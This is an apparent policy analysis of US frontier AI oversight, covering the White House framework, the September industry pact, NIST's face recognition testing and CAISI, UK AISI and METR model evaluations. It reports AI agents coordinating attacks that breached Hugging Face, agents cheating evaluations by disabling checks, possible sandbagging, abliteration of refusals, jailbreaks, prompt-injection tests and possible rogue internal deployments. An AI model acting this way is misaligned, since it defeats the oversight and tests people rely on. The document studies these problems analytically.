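People at the meeting described parts of the framework to reporters. A covered frontier model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release.

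That preference makes the review more realistic, since testers see roughly what customers will get, but it also means the review happens late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial attacks and divided up work. A review in the last month before launch could easily miss something that happens this early. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

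The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, which the White House has still kept private. A White House official told Axios only that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. The White House did not answer when asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Yet officials told the companies at the same meeting that they planned a public event to promote the framework. Some secrecy would be easy to defend, since a detailed account of how the government stores unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal one. The definition of a covered model and the length of a review seem unlikely to help a thief.

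Smaller developers complained that they could not sensibly volunteer for a process they knew almost nothing about. Officials had not invited them to the briefing, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework anyway.

Their other complaint was about competition. If customers come to see a government review as a seal of approval, they may prefer the closed models that can get one. The framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release, but companies that publish weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some people thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects could be real, since a bank might want a reviewed model and a start-up developing its own would be glad to skip the review.

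The exclusion also leaves out the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry U.S. officials, though the Center can still test them.

Critics outside the industry disagreed about what was wrong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the beginnings of a licensing system more burdensome than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat sponsoring a rival bill, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument favors an agency like NIST over the NSA, but civilian status doesn't guarantee openness, since the Center is a civilian agency and had stopped publishing its assessments two months earlier.

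### The September pact

Eight weeks later, on September 29, Trump took a more public step when he and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to judge whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the pact "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

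The companies that signed are not the same ones that let the Center test their models:

| Company | Announced testing agreement with the Center | Signed the September pact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Google | Yes, May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes, May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, May 2026 | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
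| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No |

Meta has promised to have an auditor of its choosing check its controls, but it has no announced agreement to let the Center test its models.

Trump suggested at the signing that about ten people would watch over the pact. On October 4 he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group also has to settle arguments within a deeply divided Cabinet (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). When it began work in mid-October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

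The pact had no dates until the White House published a schedule on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. She lists five officials at the meeting that set the dates, none of them from NIST.

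This monitoring is weak because each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Financial audits work in much the same way, but the law requires them, accountants follow common standards and a regulator inspects the auditors. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), where he called the pact a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

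Ferguson's role could give the pact some force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one. But the commission would have to choose to sue a company that the president had just praised for policing itself.

Companies have a mixed record with this kind of promise. In 2023 the Biden White House got leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the companies on how well they had kept them. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. They were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score badly. Anyone judging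 the September pact from outside will face the same problem.

### Better access, better tests?

The third premise is the most convincing in principle. A tester with a version of a model without safeguards can measure what the model knows, and a tester who can question its engineers will waste less time. But good tests also require the tester to keep its questions from developers. If developers see them, they can train a model on them, and its score will then be weak evidence of what it can do with new ones.

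Scale AI, for example, wrote a chemistry test called DualChem for the government. Scale and the Center signed their CRADA in February 2025. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government specialists then helped set the scope and the categories of questions. Scale's chemists wrote 600 questions on subjects such as designing and purifying molecules, and experts with PhDs reviewed the questions.

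*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), by Scale's research lead, reports how frontier models answered chemistry questions that could each come from an honest chemist or from somebody planning harm. More than thirty models averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32% alone and 48% with a model's help, a large improvement, though on written questions rather than in a laboratory. Models often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway.

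This arrangement gives the Center tests that such a small office would struggle to produce itself, because it would need enough chemists and other specialists to write and check 600 questions in every field it cares about. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build more such tests in other areas, and that the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Scale has also published how the models performed, which a private partner can do even when the Center has stopped publishing.

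The drawback is that Scale is part of the industry it helps to test. It sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, and in June 2025, four months after the CRADA, Meta bought 49% of the company. Fenkell said that Scale had withheld the test data so that no model had been exposed to it before. That is the right policy, but the Center has to trust Scale to follow it, because Scale writes the questions and so knows them. Scale also has a reason to find risks worth testing for, because it would profit if the government ordered more tests, but its customers would prefer that it find few.

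None of this shows that anyone shaped DualChem's questions to suit a customer, and it is less likely because the government picked the subject. But a test can still make models look safer if its questions leave out the steps where models help most, and only an experienced chemist would notice. The Center could guard against this by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them from every company, including Scale, but it would need more chemists of its own.

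## What NIST's face recognition tests show about measurement without regulation

Scale's chemistry questions are useful only while AI developers cannot see them. Since about 2000, NIST has likewise tested face recognition software on photographs it does not release. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST has no power over what face recognition companies sell, but companies from many countries submit their software and advertise their rankings. If a standards agency can change an industry by measurement alone, the change should be visible in face recognition.

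### How the tests work

A face recognition program turns each of two photographs of faces into a list of numbers, compares the lists, and gives the pair a similarity score. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the program classifies the photographs as showing the same person if the score reaches it.

NIST publishes a fixed interface that specifies what a program must accept and return. Developers write their software to fit it and send it in, and NIST staff run the software on NIST's computers without studying how it works inside. The tests are free and open to developers anywhere, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), a talk by the scientist who leads them. Developers agree in advance that NIST may publish the results under their names.

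The photographs come from government work such as arrests and visa applications. The main collection for database searches held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people when NIST (2018) described it. Developers never receive these photographs, so they cannot train their software on them.

Face recognition programs do two main tasks. In verification, a program compares two photographs, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In identification, it searches a database for one face.

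Face recognition software's false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people in which it declares a match. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person in which it doesn't. Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a claim that a system is "99% accurate" means little unless the seller gives both rates.

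Small error rates can add up quickly in a database search. Grother's example is a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. An honest visitor's face goes through 500 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500 ≈ 500/1,000,000 = 1 in 2,000.

If 10,000 honest people visit in a day, the system wrongly flags about five of them. With a database of 12 million people and the same threshold, each search would produce about twelve false matches on average. The operator would have to raise the threshold and accept that the system will miss more of the people it is looking for. (Some search programs avoid this problem, because their false matches hardly increase as the database grows.)

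### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By 2019 many critics said that face recognition worked badly on black women. They often cited two studies of a different technology, software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured the errors of face recognition itself by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from immigration benefit applications, and pictures taken at border crossings.

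NIST used the same match threshold for everyone, as most real systems do. Many academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in false matches.

False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality application portraits, false matches were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

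Large gaps were common but not inevitable. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, and a few search programs, including ones from Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable differences in false matches. Grother and colleagues chose not to average the results across algorithms, because a buyer normally uses only one. Instead, they published more than 1,200 pages of charts, most showing results for individual algorithms, and advised owners to know their own algorithm.

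### The program in 2026

NIST now calls the program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST has separate tests for related tasks, such as estimating age and detecting a passport photograph that blends two people's faces.

Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to the verification test, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Software from Iris ID, a company near the middle of the table, failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of photos of the same person in its best category, at a false match rate of one in a million. Idemia announced in August 2026 that it had come first in every mugshot category of the search test, including one with a database of 12 million people. It also reported cutting its errors in visa searches by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

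The demographic gaps remain. NIST last updated its public table of them in March 2025, according to *FRTE Demographics*. In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed results for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, a company whose software is among the most accurate in the verification test. The algorithm made about one false match in 16,000 comparisons when it compared young Polish men with one another, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate.

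### What publication changed

Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. Most of this improvement in accuracy probably came from neural networks, which NIST did not invent. But the tests show developers how far behind they are, and publishing the results gives them a commercial reason to catch up. For example, Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust resubmitted its software and rose from 289th to 178th in one category.

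Publication did less to reduce demographic differences. NIST had been giving developers their results by demographic group since 2017, hoping they would fix the problem. In 2019 Grother and colleagues conceded that developers' main incentive in the tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to change their reporting to push developers towards equal false match rates, and the public table now ranks algorithms on several measures of equality. The Innovatrics result suggests that this has not been enough. Companies improve the results their customers compare, and most customers probably compare rankings on the main leaderboard.

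Companies use NIST's test results to sell their systems, although Grother's slides state that the tests are not a certification or a procurement decision. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) presented its August results as proof of its industry leadership. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* states that key American government programs already use the most accurate technologies. The association represents companies that sell these systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it would make sense for a government to buy the systems that rank highest in its own tests. Buyers can also ignore the rankings or keep using old software, and Grother lists outdated algorithms as a continuing risk.

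The 2019 study gave both sides of the public debate better evidence but did not settle it. NIST accurately announced that most algorithms showed demographic differences, while the Security Industry Association emphasized, also accurately, that the best ones had "undetectable" differences.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false match rates can differ more than a hundredfold between groups, but the absolute difference is often below one percentage point, and many algorithms are 98–99% accurate for every group. The accuracy figure covers false non-matches, though, and small differences in false match rates grow when a search compares each face with many others. Suppose the casino used the Innovatrics algorithm at the threshold Grother showed, with a list of 500 people of the visitor's own sex, age group and country. By the same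 formula, it would wrongly flag about 3% of the young Polish men and nearly all of the elderly Nigerian women. A sensible operator would choose a much stricter threshold for a search, but this would not necessarily close the gap.

### What the tests could not reach

NIST tests algorithms, but harm comes from the whole systems that use them. The 2019 study tested prototypes, which developers did not necessarily sell in that form. It also excluded internet photographs and surveillance video, and did not examine how cameras affect the results.

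For police work, the biggest omission from NIST's tests is the human reviewer. Police often set the threshold to zero, so the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps fifty, whether or not the suspect is in the database. A detective then decides whether any of them is the right person. Grother's talk includes two men whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. A lower false match rate would not by itself have prevented these arrests, because somebody still had to look at the candidates and reject them all. People are generally bad at comparing strangers' faces, especially when tired or in a hurry. The Department of Homeland Security tests complete systems in simulated field conditions, separately from NIST's tests.

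NIST also cannot see the training data. Grother and colleagues noticed that some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, and suspected that their developers had trained them on more of those faces. This is plausible, but the researchers had only the finished software and did not try to establish what caused the errors. A regulator with the power to demand records could have asked the developers what data they used.

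The tests also cannot cover a company that does not take part. Amazon was selling face recognition to American police at the time of the 2019 study but did not submit an algorithm, so the 1,200 pages of charts could not help a police department considering Amazon's product.

NIST had been publishing error rates for face recognition for years and had warned buyers to check their own systems, but it could not require Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to do so. Another agency had to act, and in December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The commission reported that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches.

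### Carrying the method over to AI models

NIST is now trying the same method on AI models. On July 27, 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Information Technology Laboratory runs separately from the Center. Outside organizations can supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST then tests the models and posts the scores under the submitters' names.

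Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the program as focused on AI safety, but its first three tests are about useful scientific and practical work. It launched with results from a single model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better in all three tests:

| Test | What the model receives | What it must answer | Trials | Example model's score |
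|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Part of a chart of a tiny electronic device's behavior | The probabilities of no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
| Human genome | A picture of a small region and a list of genetic variants | Whether every variant on the list is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
| Public safety | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (detection cost) |

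Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the genome test, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. A developer that advertises its model's scientific ability would find that result hard to dismiss, because the developer could not have trained the model on the questions and NIST would have done the scoring.

The program is still very small. NIST (2026) plans to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases, as capacity and interest allow, but gives no dates. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on other data and tasks. Four conditions determine whether the program can do for frontier models what the older program did for face recognition.

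A face recognition program returns a score that NIST can compare with a threshold. AITE gets similarly simple outputs by asking for a yes, a no or a few probabilities. This works for many questions about what a model can recognize, but much less well for an agent that spends hours breaking into a network, because the agent can take thousands of routes and its result depends on the tools and time it gets.

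In August, NIST also released a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), that helps organizations build their own tests rather than use a standard one, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. Custom tests can better match how a company uses AI. But if every organization designs its own, nobody can use the results to rank 350 products, and ranking is what made face recognition companies compete.

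Face recognition tests have a ground truth that everyone can accept, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Even so, NIST has had to correct its records, and the corrections lowered measured error rates although the software had not improved. When NIST replaced one mugshot collection with another that had more reliable identity labels, measured false non-match rates fell substantially (NIST, 2019). Later it removed images such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, which reduced the measured miss rates of every algorithm (NIST, 2021).

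AITE relies on experts to label its quantum dot charts, which is reasonable for a narrow technical question. No comparable answer key exists for whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Testers can ask the model about each step, but they cannot carry out the attack to see whether the answers form a working plan. A government that had trouble labeling mugshots should expect to make more mistakes when judging this risk.

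Secret test data is the easiest part of NIST's method to copy, and tests of frontier models need it more than tests of face recognition software do, because developers train frontier models on much of the internet. But NIST has two advantages in keeping its data secret that testers of frontier models may lack. It got millions of photographs from agencies that had collected them for other reasons, whereas someone has to write most questions about dangerous chemistry. It also runs the software on its own computers. If a developer keeps its frontier model on its own servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to save them.

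Under AITE, NIST asks developers to submit their models, which it treats as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. A university with an open model will probably accept this, but a company that spent billions of dollars producing its weights may not, regardless of what its agreement with the Center allows.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Outsiders have to rely on NIST to find flaws in the questions comparable to the faces on T-shirts in its face recognition photos.

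Developers sent NIST finished algorithms in 2019, and its staff tested them without training them further. Each result applies to a specific version, which a buyer can ask for by name. AI developers often change a model's instructions, safeguards and tools after release, and any of these changes can make an old result misleading. NIST partly addressed this problem in an earlier AI test called ARIA. Its rules, which ML Strategies quotes, let a system adapt during a user's session but required that testers always be able to reset it to the same starting point. That keeps a model stable during the test, but the developer can still change it afterward.

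Even if NIST met all four conditions, incentives could still be a problem. A face recognition company wants the highest score it can get, so NIST can usually assume that the company has sent its best work. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is better for the developer. It could submit a weaker version of its model or train the model to refuse the test's questions, and either would improve its place on a leaderboard.

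## How deeply the Center can test a frontier model

If a developer sent the Center a weakened model, a tester who saw only the model's answers would probably not notice. A tester who could also read its reasoning, train it further or question the engineers would have a better chance of noticing. How deeply the Center can test a model therefore depends mostly on the access the developer gives, and partly on whether the Center has the staff and time to use it.

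### The ladder of access

| Access | What it lets a tester learn |
|---|---|
| The public product | What customers, including criminals, can get the model to do |
| An unreleased version | The same things, while the developer can still fix them |
| A version with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Reasoning records | How the model reached its answer, and whether it cheated, held back or noticed the test |
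| Weights | What extra training or changes inside the model can bring out |
| Internal data and staff | How the company itself uses the model, what has gone wrong, and how fast its models are improving |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The public version refuses, as it would if an ordinary criminal asked. A version with fewer safeguards tries but gets stuck halfway. Its reasoning record may show that it stopped because the hospital looked fake, or that it got that far only by finding the answers online. A tester with the weights can train the model on similar attacks and try again, as a well-funded thief would. An engineer at the company may know of an internal agent that did much the same thing last month without being asked.

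Most frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of these steps, so testers may need separate access to the full record. That record is useful but not completely reliable, because a model's written reasoning can omit something that affected its answer.

Access doesn't always come in this order, because anyone can download the weights of an open Chinese model without speaking to its developer.

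### What the Center has tested

In late 2024, the Center (then the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. NIST's list of the Center's later publications includes no comparable report on an unreleased American model.

The Center has kept testing American models, though. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the Center's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. According to Transformer, the Center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models in 2026, days before the Commerce Department's export restrictions took it offline. DeepLearning.AI reported in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* that all five companies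 with testing agreements have agreed to give the Center models with few or no safeguards.

The best public evidence of the Center's access to American models comes from its reports on Chinese models, which use American ones for comparison. For its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the Center used versions of three American models without their "system-level" safeguards, which are filters outside the model that check prompts and answers. These versions still had the refusals that developers had trained into them. One of the three was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with only about 50 organizations by May. The Center reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it probably did not hold their weights.

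The Center did have the weights of the Chinese models. It downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, which kept its test questions away from Z.ai and DeepSeek. In this one respect, it has examined Chinese models more deeply than American ones. But it has no access to Chinese developers' staff or records, and it normally gets their models when everyone else does. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it chose to hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to prepare for a model that nobody can withdraw once its weights are released.

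The Center's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By May 2026 the cost comparison had changed. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest comparable American model, on five of seven tests. The result was awkward for the Center, whose tasks include promoting American technology abroad.

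The same evaluation shows why governments shouldn't rely on developers' own scores. On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it performed more like GPT-5, then eight months old, on the tests the Center's staff had committed to in advance.

Since the reported halt on publishing in June 2026, the Center has released three more assessments, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3).

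### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report that the Center finished on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai released the model. It covers nine tests of ability. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
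| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
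| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a vulnerable copy and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns a little credit for crashing the program and the most for running the attacker's own code. CTF Archive Diamond has 285 hard hacking puzzles in which the model has to find hidden text. In PortBench, the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and the Center runs hidden checks on the result. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to repair real open-source software.

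The Center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and in hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older.

PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that the Center keeps private. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. The model trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 38 on PortBench. Some of this difference may be because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. But developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident.

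To combine the results, the Center borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The Center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

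A single score for ability can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles but much lower on building browser attacks. ExploitBench is therefore a better measure of the risk to browsers than the combined score.

The Center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. It sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a crime, so a criminal could get the same help by leaving out the malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

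In another test, the Center hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar and documents of a simulated office to see whether they could take over the model. None of the publicly available attacks worked. An automated attacker that kept improving its attempts took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but less time than against closed American ones.

This is careful work for a small office. The staff reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. In mathematics they used Z.ai's recommended prompt, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. But the biology test measured only how often the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would look as dangerous as a correct one.

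The Center also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can try to remove them by "abliteration", which finds and deletes the pattern inside a model associated with refusing. The Center acknowledged that its results were only a lower bound because it had not removed the refusals. It had the weights and needed nobody's permission, so the most likely obstacle was a lack of staff time.

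### TRAINS and the classified tests

For subjects that depend on secret knowledge, such as nuclear weapons, the Center relies on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency group it chairs. The group is meant to respond quickly and draws on each agency's specialists, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, but it has not disclosed its tests.

This arrangement could let agencies share a result without sharing the secrets behind it. If an Energy Department laboratory tested an unreleased model on weapon design in a secure facility, it could tell the Center that the model was dangerous without revealing which of the model's answers were right. The government keeps secret how often TRAINS works this way, and the Center officially leads only unclassified evaluations. The Center's published work may therefore understate what the government as a whole knows about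 American models.

Executive Order 14409 created a separate classified test of hacking ability under the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes having research centers that already do secret work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while the government still makes the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Their assessment would add time to a review that can last at most 30 days, but a second look seems worth a few of those days.

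### Methods papers

The Center also writes guidance on how to test models, which can help testers who have far more access than it does.

The Center's researchers have described several ways AI agents cheat on evaluations. Some agents found published solutions to hacking puzzles on the internet. Others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it, or got faulty code through a programming test by disabling the checks. These agents scored as though they had done the work, which is another reason the final score alone is shallow evidence. Testers can prevent some of this cheating by cutting off internet access, but they often have to read the full record of what the agent did to detect it.

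NIST AI 800-3, the statistical companion to the Center's draft on automated tests, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the test is meant to represent. The two can differ and need different calculations, as ExecutiveGov explains. OTIS AIME, for example, has only 30 problems. Running a model on them repeatedly gives a very precise measure of its accuracy on those 30, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on 30 new ones. NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release, when users do things that no tester thought of.

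The newest draft, NIST's SP 2400-801, concerns uplift, which is how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task. Researchers usually measure it by randomly giving some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and the researchers compare how many in each group succeed.

Such experiments have to be large. Imagine 40 people in each group, with 12 succeeding without the model and 20 with it. The success rates are 30% and 50%, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

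√(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 41. The model might be a great help or none at all. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many volunteers, 320 in total, and they would need laboratory space and supervision if the task were practical. On its present budget, the Center could not run many of these. By the time it had finished one, the developer might well have released a better model.

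The Center has also signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without copying it. If the software worked for frontier models, it could help with a long-running dispute over access by letting the Center test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is much larger and better funded than the Center, but it has no regulatory powers either. It also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Developers of frontier models publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the Center found.

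This comparison is informative but a little unfair to the Center, because companies write their own system cards and some of the Center's findings may be too sensitive to publish. The Center can also find serious problems, as it did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Still, the difference is hard to explain by secrecy alone when it appears in several cards from two companies that work with both institutes.

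UK AISI has invested in expensive tests. Besides short tasks at four levels of difficulty, it builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used one to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

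Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can try that many times. But the fake network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had left a way through. Because of how Moonshot AI was hosting Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models.

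The Center also benefits from the partnership by running many of its tests on Inspect, free software that the British institute developed.

More money doesn't remove the limits of voluntary testing. When the institute examined GPT-5.5, its specialists found a single jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. A regulator could have delayed the release until that check was done.

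The British institute is also closer to officials who can act. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. These connections may help it get access to models, since a company has more reason to cooperate with a tester whose advice reaches the prime minister.

### METR inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has had more access to the companies than the Center describes in any of its published work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI.

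METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR could not have reached this conclusion from tests of the public products, because the conclusion depends on how well each company monitors its own systems.

METR's next project was deeper but covered only Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staffing, and internal test results for released and unreleased models.

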